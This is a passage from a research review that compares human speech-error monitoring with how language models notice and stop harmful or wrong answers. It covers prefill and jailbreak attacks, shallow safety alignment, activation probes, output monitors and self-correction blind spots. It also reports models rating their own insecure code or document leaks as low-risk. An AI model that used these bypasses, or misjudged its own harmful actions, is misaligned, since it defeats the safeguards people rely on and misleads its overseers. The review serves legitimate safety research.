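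The probe could partly have learned one model's style, because all the harmful training examples came from a single GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, while the harmless ones came from other sources. The long openings used in the tests came from the same GPT model, so they can't rule this out. Other people's attack methods provide a better test because they led Gemma to write harmful answers itself, in its own style. With the probe, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from over 50% to 2%.

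The probe might also be responding to the request, since activations at the header depend on the whole conversation. But the harmful and harmless cases overlapped heavily when only the request was present, so something in the answer must also affect the probe's output.

Other researchers have found similar information in models that fail to refuse. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) disguised harmful requests in ways that got past existing defences, and found that the models' activations still distinguished these requests from ordinary ones. *HARC* (2026) reports that the activation patterns for harmfulness and refusal diverge in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some attacks suppress the refusal pattern while leaving the harmfulness pattern in place.

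None of this shows that a model checks itself, because a probe can detect information that has little effect on what the model writes.

### What the output is compared with

Levelt's speakers could compare their words with the message they had in mind. To test whether a model can do anything comparable, Lindsey showed it a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

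The model could have reached that verdict by rereading the conversation, because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey repeated the test with the same text, but added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" while the model read the sentence. (The pattern was the model's activity when asked about bread, minus its average activity for other words.) The model now often said it had meant "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

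The effect was stronger than when Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the supplied word, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't have a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on a trace of what it had been representing before the word appeared. This is probably the closest parallel in research on models to a speaker comparing a word with an intention.

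Asvin G. and Lindsey found such traces for whole topics. When they asked a chat model to think of a food and write about it, the model tended to settle on one before writing anything. Over 50 attempts, it chose from a much smaller range of foods than a model without assistant training. If the researchers began the answer with "Haggis is", the model's predictions for the rest were less certain than when they asked it to describe haggis.

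They then had Llama-3.1-70B answer similar prompts and report whether somebody else had started its answer. It usually detected short outside openings on five of their topics. But when they replaced its stored activity for "think of a food" with its activity for "describe haggis", it treated the haggis opening as its own. Equivalent swaps on all five topics reduced the probability of it reporting an outside opening, which had ranged between 56% and 99%, to below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth.

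The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. So the model makes this comparison when it has to report on its answer, and there is no sign that it does so while writing. The comparison also doesn't use the surprise signal, which operates during writing. It is therefore more like the check a person makes when a friend asks, "Did you mean to say that?" than like Levelt's inner loop.

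It is also unreliable. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 had to report whether researchers had planted a thought in its activity and what the thought was about. It succeeded about 20% of the time in the best conditions, with no false alarms in 100 trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect something unusual but not reliably identify it. This resembles the behavior of Nozari's patients, who rejected a wrong word without being able to offer the right one.

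Models may be better at detecting planted thoughts than they normally show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this ability to post-training and reports that removing activity associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%. But planted thoughts are artificial, and detecting one is very different from noticing that an answer is harmful.

If a model plans a harmful answer and writes it as planned, comparing the answer with the plan won't reveal the problem, just as Levelt's monitor misses a mistake that is already in the message. To catch its own harmful answer, a model needs a standard that doesn't depend on what it planned to say.

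There is some evidence that stable preferences can act as such a standard. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then supplied text arguing for the option the model didn't favour. They measured whether the model could later say the text wasn't its own, and whether it returned to its usual preference.

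Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its preference in almost half of the cases where the researchers had tampered with its reasoning. But in 32–40% of trials, the model either recognised the tampering or resisted it, but not both. When the researchers supplied the opening of the visible answer, the model went along with the opening but later identified it as foreign in 28% of trials, and changed course without identifying it as foreign in another 12%.

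Unfamiliar style mainly helped models recognise supplied text, but whether they resisted it depended mostly on whether it went against their preferences. This matters for on-policy errors, the ones a model makes itself, because they are in the model's usual style and may match its plan. If a model can return to a settled preference without first identifying the text as someone else's, it might also be able to abandon a bad answer of its own. However, a preference for indie games is very different from an aversion to harm, so the result may not extend to harmful outputs.

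### When a mismatch changes the answer

Sometimes Lindsey's model detected a planted thought only after it had started writing about it. In one trial it wrote that nothing was unusual, then continued "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters - wait, that's odd" and correctly identified the thought as being about amphitheatres. Levelt would have called this an error repair through the outer loop, since the word had to appear before the model reacted to it.

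McKenzie and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from the experiments that produced the answer about probability that began with body positions. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of the answers they disturbed and did better on a later attempt in 3.8%.

To test whether the model was reacting to the disturbance or to the off-topic text, they supplied an off-topic opening without disturbing the model's activity. The model started again 7–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded. With the disturbance on, it started again only 2–3% of the time, and about half of the attempts succeeded. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger correction, and the disturbance seems mostly to have hindered it.

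McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features of the model's activity that responded differently depending on whether an answer was paired with the right question or the wrong one. These features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic stretches as in comparison answers, and became less active once the correction began. Switching them off reduced the share of answers with a second attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, so something that helps to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text also helps to cause restarts. But about three-quarters of the restarts remained, and the researchers caution that some of the features may be involved in writing a correction rather than in detecting a problem.

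A model that wanders off topic can return to it by comparing its answer with the user's question. A harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic, so this comparison would not reveal a problem. The 7–13.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recover from a harmful answer. The work on probes also suggests that information about harm can be present in a model without stopping it.

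### A loop built from outside

If a model doesn't reliably use what it registers, engineers can add the missing parts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sanitize Your Responses* with a system called Self-Sanitize, modelled explicitly on Levelt's work and later psychology. They reasoned that people don't stop to reflect after every word, and that a model needs a quick monitor that runs while it writes.

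The monitor is a small classifier that reads the model's activations after every token and estimates the probability that the answer is leaking private information. Because a single token can be misleading, it averages the estimates over the last k tokens and raises an alarm when

(1/k) Σ p(harm) > τ

where τ is a threshold set in advance. By then, several bad tokens may already exist. The system therefore holds back the most recent tokens in a delivery buffer, and throws these away when the alarm goes off. It then gives the model a repair instruction suited to the type of leak, and has it continue from the part of the answer that the user has already seen. To the user, this looks like a short hesitation.

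Fu and colleagues tested the system on four models, using requests designed to extract private information. The monitor was about 97% accurate and usually triggered within ten tokens. It took longer with Llama 2, perhaps because that model tended to write a polite preamble before revealing anything. On average, correct guesses about personal details such as age or location fell from 45% to 3%. Recovery of information from an earlier conversation fell from 29% to under 2%.

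The models' scores on a general conversation test barely changed, from 7.05 to 7.04 out of 10. One alternative, which had the model review conversations separately, came fairly close on privacy but lowered that score to 5.17.

A design borrowed from speech research can work, at least for privacy, the only area Fu and colleagues tested. But its success is little evidence that models monitor themselves as people do. The researchers trained the classifier to recognise leaks, ordinary software interrupts the answer, and the model begins the repair because it is instructed to. The system could therefore get good results even if the model had no inner loop.

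Jiang and Pan's system gives the model a larger part in the checking. They train it to label its own unfinished answer "harmful" or "harmless" when the system asks. The number of tokens until the next check is

k = 32 × P("harmless")

so the system asks more often when the model is less sure. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, the next check comes after about 30 tokens, and if it gives 0.6, after about 19. The same model writes the answer and judges it, which is close to Levelt's idea of using ordinary comprehension as a monitor. But the system decides when to ask, and the model judges text that it has already written.

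### Uncertainty and the confident answer

According to the conflict account of self-monitoring, speakers detect likely errors from close competition between words. *Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) uses a similar signal to correct language models while they generate text.

The signal is perplexity, which measures roughly how many tokens a model is choosing between. Suppose that five tokens have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The perplexity is about 4.7. If one has 97% and the other four share the rest equally, it is about 1.2. (These figures use the standard definition. The formula printed in *Once-More* would rise as one token came to dominate, contrary to the description beside it, so it is presumably a misprint.)

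Once-More divides an answer into short units, such as sentences or steps in a calculation, and calculates the average perplexity of each. It accepts the units the model is more confident about without checking them. The experiments set the threshold so that roughly the most uncertain quarter went to a verifier, usually another copy of the same model. If the verifier rejects a unit, the model tries again with the verifier's comments, while the system makes the tokens chosen last time less likely and the alternatives more likely. If the second attempt also fails, the system goes back to an earlier point, in case the mistake began there.

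This raised the score of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, from 26.7% to 36.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 48.0% to 55.6% on graduate-level science questions. Each part of the repair also helped on its own. The mathematics score was 33.3% with only the verifier's comments and 30.3% with only the changed probabilities.

The resemblance to conflict monitoring is partial. Both methods use uncertainty as a warning. Once-More also repairs errors partly by favouring tokens that weren't chosen the first time, much as a competing word can take over in Burgess and Nozari's simulation. But high conflict triggers an alarm directly in their simulation, whereas high perplexity only leads Once-More to call a verifier. The verifier judges the unit's meaning, so Once-More combines a conflict monitor with something closer to Levelt's comprehension-based monitoring.

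Both methods can miss errors that a model makes confidently. In the cake recipe for a guest with a nut allergy, a model might add ground almonds with hardly any uncertainty because they are a common ingredient. Perplexity would stay low, so the verifier would never check the sentence, even though it would probably flag the almonds immediately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors can get past the trigger. They tested only mathematics, science and reasoning, so there is no direct evidence about how the method would handle harmful answers.

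The problem is probably worse for harmful text that a model starts on its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models are most certain when reading their own text, and less certain after an opening that departs from their plan. An uncertainty trigger should therefore respond more strongly to a bad opening written by a tester than to the same words written by the model. It could do well in tests with prefilled openings and still miss most errors in text the model generates itself.

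A monitor that looks for harm directly doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' probe and the monitor in Self-Sanitize both work this way, but they may fail when harm depends on the situation. Ground almonds are fine in most recipes, so a probe trained on obviously dangerous text might not flag them when they are harmful. A verifier that checks every sentence, regardless of the model's confidence, would be slower but seems more likely to catch an error like this.

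### What counts as an inner check

Several arrangements keep mistakes from the reader, so the result looks like a covert repair. This resemblance isn't enough to call them all inner loops, because it doesn't show how the system caught the mistake.

| Arrangement | What does the checking | Inner check by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | The model, by reading tokens that the user may not see | No, this is an outer loop out of the reader's sight |
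| Delivery buffer | Nothing, unless the service adds a monitor | No, it only delays the text |
| External classifier | A separate program that reads the text | No, it is more like an editor |
| Probe on the model's activations | A separate program that reads the model's internal activity | No, though the information comes from inside |
| Comparison with an earlier plan | The model, when somebody asks | Partly, but it happens after the words exist |

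When a model corrects a sum in its private reasoning, the system has already chosen every token of the faulty sum, and the model may have corrected it by reading those tokens. This is like a speaker working the sum out on paper and then announcing only the result. Private reasoning is the easiest to mistake for inner speech because the error stays out of the model's answer.

A true inner check would respond to internal activity that has not yet produced a token. Researchers could look for one by keeping the text the same, changing the activity and seeing whether the model then avoids a word it would otherwise have written. Lindsey's "bread" experiment changed the activity while keeping the text the same, but the model made its judgement after the word had appeared.

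McKenzie and colleagues found a hint of something closer. After Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself, it stayed on topic under continued disturbance better than its recent text could explain. They compared these answers with others that began with an equally long stretch of on-topic text and faced the same disturbance, and the improvement was 2.1 times as large after a real correction. Something in the model's activity may have kept it on course, but the model may also have corrected itself in the answers where the disturbance was easiest to resist.

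## Why models that can recognise a bad answer often continue it

Zhang and colleagues' probes could detect that an answer was harmful while the model kept writing it. So a model can have the information it needs to stop and still continue. Separating three abilities helps explain why. Recognition is being able to tell that text is wrong or harmful, attribution is treating the text as one's own or somebody else's, and action is stopping and doing something better.

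People can recognise a mistake, attribute it to themselves or act on it without doing the other two. A proofreader can spot a mistake without realising that they wrote the sentence, and a speaker can know that they said the wrong colour and let it go. With models, researchers test recognition by showing a model some text or reading its activations, attribution by asking whether it wrote the text, and action by letting it continue. These tests often give different results. Models seem to fail mostly at action when the answer is harmful, but on difficult mathematics they often fail at recognition too.

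### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered the best-known explanation for why models continue harmful answers. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so it has little influence on the tokens that follow. They called this shallow safety alignment.

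"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now old models, with the base versions, which had no safety training. The chat models nearly always refused in the same few words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This is probably because people who write those words rarely go on to do what they have just declined. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin with a refusal.

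To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had another model write harmful answers to the same requests. They fed these answers to the chat and base versions and compared their predictions at every position, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(chat) × ln[p(chat) / p(base)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero when both versions make the same predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave them 90% and 10% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%, D would be about 1.76.

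The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. That may only be because later words are easier to predict, so any two models would agree on them. But the chat models' behaviour also fitted the diagnosis, as their rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50% when the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer. A model can also miss its usual opening without anyone supplying one, because the system picks tokens partly at random.

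According to Qi and colleagues, training stops at the opening of an answer because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. Later training rewards or penalises answers that the model writes itself, but once the model has learned to refuse from the first word, it hardly ever produces a bad start that could be penalised.

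*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds a mathematical reason. In ordinary training on example answers, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Training raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 if the base model gives the "I" at the start of a refusal a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 for a word near the end that it gives a probability of 0.95. Base models predict the rest of a refusal fairly well once it has begun, so most of the learning happens at the start.

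The formal version of the argument assumes that the base model is nearly certain of every later token. If each has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. But in the measurements on two Llama models, the later tokens had probabilities closer to 0.5. At that level the model would still learn from them, so the mechanism probably explains why its predictions for these tokens change less, but not why they would hardly change at all.

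*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also describes the problem as unfinished training. It counted the tokens to which a base model gave a higher probability than its safety-trained version did, and found more of them in harmful contexts, at every position. Most were punctuation and formatting, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is related to safety.

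Shallow alignment is still a common explanation for why models continue bad answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as a known property of current models and tries to make use of it by having a model assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. Training then changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision. After the decision, the safety-trained model's predictions become similar to those of its unaligned counterpart again. This method may well lead to better decisions, but there is no sign that it would help a model that had already made a bad one.

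*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence that stays high through both the reasoning and the final answer. The divergence stays very low on general questions. This suggests that training doesn't have to be shallow, but a high divergence only shows that the model's later predictions have changed. To find out whether the model would abandon a harmful answer, researchers have to start one for it and see whether it continues.

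### The same error in two places

Ordinary mistakes allow a cleaner test because it is easier to check whether the model can recognise them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in the user's message and in their own answer. If a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3", a model will usually explain that the answer is 2, but if its own answer already begins with "The answer is 3", it may stop there without correcting the error.

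Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted an error, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from language models. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in model's answer) / P(correct | error in user's message)

where "correct" means that the model reaches the right final answer. A value of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference. A value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own answer, although it can fix the same error for a user.

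On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own answer. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 97.1%.

The 14 open models, none of which reasoned before answering, averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. It got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the error was the user's, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own answer, so ignorance can't explain the failures.

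Results varied widely between models. When the error was in their own answers, Llama 4 Scout still got 97.6% of the trivial questions right, while Qwen3-14B got 0.4%. Because the measure is a ratio, it can also make a small gap look large. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 88.9%, but it solved only 18.1% of them even when the error was the user's. A model also gets full credit for silent bypass, where it ignores the error and reaches the right answer anyway, but none for noticing an error it can't fix.

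Adding a single word made a large difference. When Tsui put "Wait" after the error in the model's answer, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. These are the average scores of the 14 models:

| Problems | Error in model's answer | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

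"But" and "However" also worked, though less well. So the models could often fix the error but didn't until an editing term appeared. Every answer in the test contained an error, though, and "Wait" suggests that there is one, so the results don't show how often the same word would lead a model to make a correct answer wrong.

### Is it about ownership or about starting afresh?

Moving the error into the user's message changes two things at once. The error now belongs to someone else, and the model is at the start of a new answer. Safety training has most of its effect at that point, and models have probably learned to point out mistakes there too. The result therefore doesn't establish that models go easy on their own work. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the two changes, and so makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

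There is good evidence that the role matters inside the model. Tsui recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the error, and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

d = average of (h in model's answer − h in user's message)

Here h is the list of activations, and Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own answer should make the error look more like the user's. On the school problems, subtracting three times d raised Llama's score from 1.9% to 25.8%. Using a random direction of the same size left the score at 1.9%, and adding d instead of subtracting it reduced the score to zero. Subtracting d also worked for Llama on the other two sets of problems, although Tsui calculated d only from the school problems.

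That effect is real but well short of the 65.2% Llama reached when the error was the user's. At a higher strength, Llama occasionally wrote the header that marks the start of an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its earlier words were a message to answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that inserting the header again brings refusals back, and suggests that starting a new turn is at least part of what helps.

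"Wait" seems to work differently. It barely moved the activations along the role direction (equivalent to subtracting 0.09d in Llama and 0.01d in Qwen), yet both models corrected far more errors. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that words like "wait" tend to come before a second look.

Other experiments change who the text is attributed to. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) measured how often models explicitly flagged an error in their own intermediate work, then changed the role attached to it. Relabelling raised the rate by 30 percentage points, from 53.3%, for Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode, but did not raise it for gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model that had already flagged 76.7% of errors. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' answers with counterarguments. Models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when told that the argument was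 their own earlier reasoning. All seven models showed the effect, but for two of them it was below one point. Attribution therefore influences models, but simply stating who wrote a text has a much smaller effect than moving an error from one turn to another.

### What training on corrections changes

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the median answer contains no correction marker such as "Wait" or "Hold on", and even at the 95th percentile there is only one. People prefer polished answers, so few training examples contain a mistake followed by a correction. By contrast, in two collections written by reasoning models, the median example has 30 markers in one and 170 in the other.

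To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by an average of 76.0% across the three sets of problems. Over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

Part of the improvement comes from the way the blind spot is calculated, though. After training, the model did worse on two of the three sets when the error was in the user's message, and a lower score there makes the calculated blind spot smaller. On the trivial questions, its score rose from 13.6% to 61.9% when the error was in its own answer, but fell from 79.7% to 67.8% when the error was in the user's message. The blind spot fell from 82.9% to 8.8%, but it would have fallen only to about 22% if the score for errors in the user's message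 had stayed the same. Most of the gain is still real, and it is impressive for so little training.

Reasoning models, which train on far more text of this kind, had small blind spots, and some were negative. Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because it can answer with or without reasoning first. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from errors in its own answers 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" when the model answered without reasoning raised the rate to 79.3%.

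### Errors that models make themselves

The main objection to the 64.5% figure is that Tsui planted the errors. A model may never make such mistakes on its own, and a planted error may look out of place in its answer. Tsui planted them because otherwise there is no way to tell whether a model failed to correct an error or didn't know enough to correct it.

Tsui also tested on-policy errors, which were mistakes in mathematics and facts that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected. The models' success rate on these errors in their own answers was zero by definition, so the formula can't be used here. When Tsui instead presented each error as the user's, the models reached the right answer for only 4.3–10.8% of them.

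This is much lower than 64.5%, but the two numbers measure different things. The higher one compares success rates on errors that a model can often fix. The lower one is the share of a model's uncorrected errors that it demonstrably could have fixed. It leaves out errors that the model corrected as it wrote and those it would recognise but couldn't fix. The samples were also small, with as few as 76 errors in one case, so the percentages are uncertain.

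I would expect harmful answers to be more like the planted errors in this respect.

A model that refuses a request when it writes the whole answer itself can recognise the problem, but a model that gets a hard sum wrong may never have been able to solve it.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that planted errors can make self-checking look better than it is. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. Each action appeared either in a user's message in a fresh conversation or in the model's own turn. Models were more lenient when the action was in their own turn, and most lenient when they really had produced it. The effect was much weaker or absent when the action in their turn came from another model or a person.

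The models were most lenient toward their own work when it was bad. In a fresh conversation, they rated a randomly chosen piece of working code above a faulty one 99% of the time. When they rated code they had just written in the same answer, this fell to 89%. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when it had leaked them itself. Letting the models reason more didn't consistently help.

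Merely telling a model that it had written something had very little effect, so the models must have been responding to the conversation itself. The models were also asked directly about the quality of their work. If they misjudge it even then, they are unlikely to do better when nobody asks.

### Resisting text without disowning it

When Wang and colleagues inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's preferences, whether the model recognised that somebody else had written the text was only weakly connected to whether it broke away from it. The connection should be stronger if models continue bad answers because they mistake the words for their own. The kind of mismatch between recognising the text and breaking away from it also depended on where the text was inserted.

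| Where the researchers inserted text | Identified it but went along | Changed course without identifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the visible answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models and every kind of insertion, the correlation between identifying the inserted text and resisting it was only 0.08. The question about authorship came afterwards, so a model that answered correctly may not have detected anything unusual while it was writing. When models were asked only to continue a conversation with replaced turns, they almost never mentioned the replacements.

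So a model may continue a bad answer even when it judges that the answer isn't its own. Training that relied on spotting text from another source would also do nothing about harmful answers the model wrote itself.

### Restoring refusal inside the model

If models still recognise a bad answer while writing it but fail to act on that recognition, strengthening whatever links the two should make them stop. Researchers have tried this by changing models' internal activity partway through an answer.

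*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two signals, one associated with harm and the other with refusal, as models processed a harmful opening. Both weakened as the opening got longer. The refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless conversations, but the harm signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model went on writing. When the model did recover, the refusal signal had come back more strongly.

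Their system reads both signals just before the answer begins. If they suggest that the request is risky, the system strengthens the refusal signal whenever that signal falls too low. In three open models, harmful continuations after a 500-token opening fell from 83–94% to at most 2.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 5.3 percentage points. A fourth model did less well, with 11.5% of continuations still harmful on one set of requests.

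A control experiment weakens this explanation for Gemma 4. Pushing the model's activity in random directions worked almost as well as restoring refusal, so almost any disturbance may have been enough to break off the harmful answer. In the other three models, random directions left many more harmful continuations. The main measure also covers only whether the new text is harmful, and text can be harmless without being a proper recovery.

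Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran similar experiments on small open models. Strengthening the harm signal throughout the answer made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse 48% of the time, compared with 14% for a random change of the same size. Adding the fuller pattern of activity that normally accompanies the model's refusals raised the rate to 74%, even when it was added only in the first half of the answer, where a random change had no effect. The harm signal therefore influences refusal, but adding the fuller pattern restored refusal more often.

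Kwon measured the original harm signal at the end of the user's request, before the answer began, so nothing in the answer could have altered it. The signal shows that the model had registered the request as harmful, which is not quite the same as detecting that its answer had gone wrong.

Kwon also tested whether a harmful opening suppresses a safety mechanism or whether the model is just continuing the text in front of it. Kwon blocked the model's attention to the opening while it wrote the next few words. In a base model with no safety training, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while removing the same amount of attention from other text made no difference. A base model has no safety mechanism to suppress, so the opening's effect must be largely ordinary continuation. Safety training affected what the model wrote instead. The chat model sometimes refused, whereas the base model's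 text deteriorated.

A model continues a bad answer mainly because it is built to continue text, and its training has rarely taught it to do anything else once a bad answer is under way. This fits well with shallow alignment.

### Newer models

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that studies from 2024 found models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make it worse. The paper suggests having a model review its work in a fresh session, so that the work no longer appears as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues' results support this idea, although *Cross-Context Review* didn't measure the blind spot itself.

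Reasoning models are better at correcting themselves, but perhaps not by as much as Tsui's small blind spots suggest. *FoE* (2026) examined the errors that build up in reasoning models' work and found that reflection removed very few of them. Reflection also became rarer and shallower after the model's first solution. When the researchers inserted a message pointing out an error, models often made a "fake correction", changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic.

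Current frontier models can revise their decisions when asked, with mixed results. *SIRIS* (2026) asked 13 models to judge whether recommendations still held despite errors in the simulator they were based on, and then to review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. GPT-6 Astra improved mostly by returning to valid recommendations it had wrongly abandoned.

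But reviewing an answer in a later turn is an easier test than recovering in the middle of one. Tsui's method requires a prefilled opening, which most commercial models don't accept, so there is no directly comparable measurement of the blind spot for the newest ones.

### Speakers also miss more of their own errors

According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, experiments have found that people, too, detect more errors in someone else's speech than in their own. The balance between the errors of meaning and errors of form they detect is the same in both cases, which suggests that people use similar skills to check their own speech and other people's.

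Brain damage can widen the gap between recognising an error and correcting it. A patient with aphasia known as G. detected 84% of the sound errors in other people's speech, compared with 86% for healthy listeners. G. also made many sound errors when speaking and often tried several times to repair them, but managed to produce the right sounds only 38% of the time.

The close resemblance to models may well be superficial. Speakers have to plan their next words while listening to their last ones, and because they already know what they meant to say, they may hear what they expected to hear. A listener has neither problem. A model receives the same words whether they are in its own answer or in the user's message, and it has no separate task of speaking to interfere with processing them.

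Lack of practice is also unlikely to explain why people miss their own errors. They grow up hearing and making repairs, whereas the models with the largest blind spots had seen hardly any in their example answers. Training on a few thousand examples removed much of the problem in Llama, and the word "Wait" removed most of it in other models without any training. Nothing suggests that teaching speakers to say "wait" would help them catch most of the errors they miss.

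## How quickly an error is followed by a stop

By the time a speaker stops to correct an error, the listener has usually heard some of it. Similarly, a user may see part of a harmful answer before the model or a separate monitor stops it, and how much they see depends on how long the stop takes.

Researchers who time self-repairs measure two intervals. The error-to-cutoff time runs from the start of the error to the moment speech stops, and the cutoff-to-repair time runs from then to the start of the correction. For example, if the "ye-" in "to the ye-, to the orange node" lasted 180 milliseconds and a pause of 120 milliseconds followed, the error-to-cutoff time would be 180 milliseconds and the cutoff-to-repair time would be 120 milliseconds.

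The error-to-cutoff time includes both noticing the error and stopping speech. *Timing and tempo in spontaneous phonological error repair* (Plug and Carter, 2014) cites several studies that estimate stopping takes roughly 150–250 milliseconds. A speaker who stops 100 milliseconds into a wrong word must therefore have noticed the error before starting to say the word. The cutoff-to-repair time shows how far the speaker had got with planning the correction when speech stopped. If there is no gap, the speaker planned the correction while still talking.

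### Stopping at once

Levelt proposed that speakers stop as soon as they detect something to repair, allowing for a short, constant lag of about 200 milliseconds or less. He called this the main interruption rule. Under this rule, every part of speech production halts together, so people should stop wherever they are, even in the middle of a word.

Speakers often stop inside a word. His did so 172 times, and in 67 of those cases the fragment couldn't have been a Dutch word. In 36 of the 67, they stopped during the opening consonants. They also stopped at the ends of phrases more often than chance would predict, though probably because they noticed more errors there.

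Speakers seemed to make an exception to the rule to finish words that were correct. When they stopped at the faulty word itself, they cut it short 26% of the time. When they had already gone on to later words, which had nothing wrong with them, they cut the current word short only 13% of the time.

Speakers broke off inside the word they went on to replace in 23% of error repairs but in only 7% of appropriateness repairs, which replace a correct word with a better one. Levelt's explanation is that breaking off a word signals to the listener that it is wrong. Someone who has said "a blue spot" and would prefer "a blue disc" has no reason to send that signal. Speakers finish correct words more often than wrong ones, which counts against another explanation he considered, that a word runs to its end once started. His amended rule is that speakers stop at once unless the word they are saying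 is correct, in which case they tend to finish it.

In the other 77% of error repairs, speakers finished the wrong word. Levelt assumed that in most of these they didn't notice the error until the word was over. He may be right, since speakers break off long wrong words more often than short ones, which makes sense if a long word gives them more time to notice. But researchers can't observe when a speaker notices an error, and if they infer it from when the speaker stops, no result could count against the rule.

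### What the timings show

Levelt measured delays in syllables. Blackmer and Mitton (1991) were the first to time repairs in spontaneous speech. In *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, they studied 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers began their corrections sooner than any existing theory predicted. In the 1989 version of the perceptual loop theory, speakers plan the repair after they stop, so there should always be a gap between the stop and the repair, but a substantial share of the callers' error corrections had no gap.

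Blackmer and Mitton concluded that people can plan a correction while talking and that the main interruption rule didn't fit their data. The second conclusion is less secure, because even a speaker who follows the rule and stops as quickly as possible keeps talking for up to 200 milliseconds after noticing an error, and could plan a short correction in that time.

Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001), in *Error Monitoring in Speech Production*, built this idea into a computer model of the perceptual loop. When the monitor detects an error, the model starts to stop speech and plan the repair at the same time. Parsing a word takes 100 milliseconds, comparing it with the target takes 50 and stopping takes 150, for a total of 300. Speech begins partway through this process, so it stops about 200 milliseconds into the word. Restarting the plan takes 50 milliseconds and working out the sounds takes 110 per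 syllable, so the sounds of a one-syllable correction are ready 160 milliseconds after the error is detected, almost exactly when speech stops.

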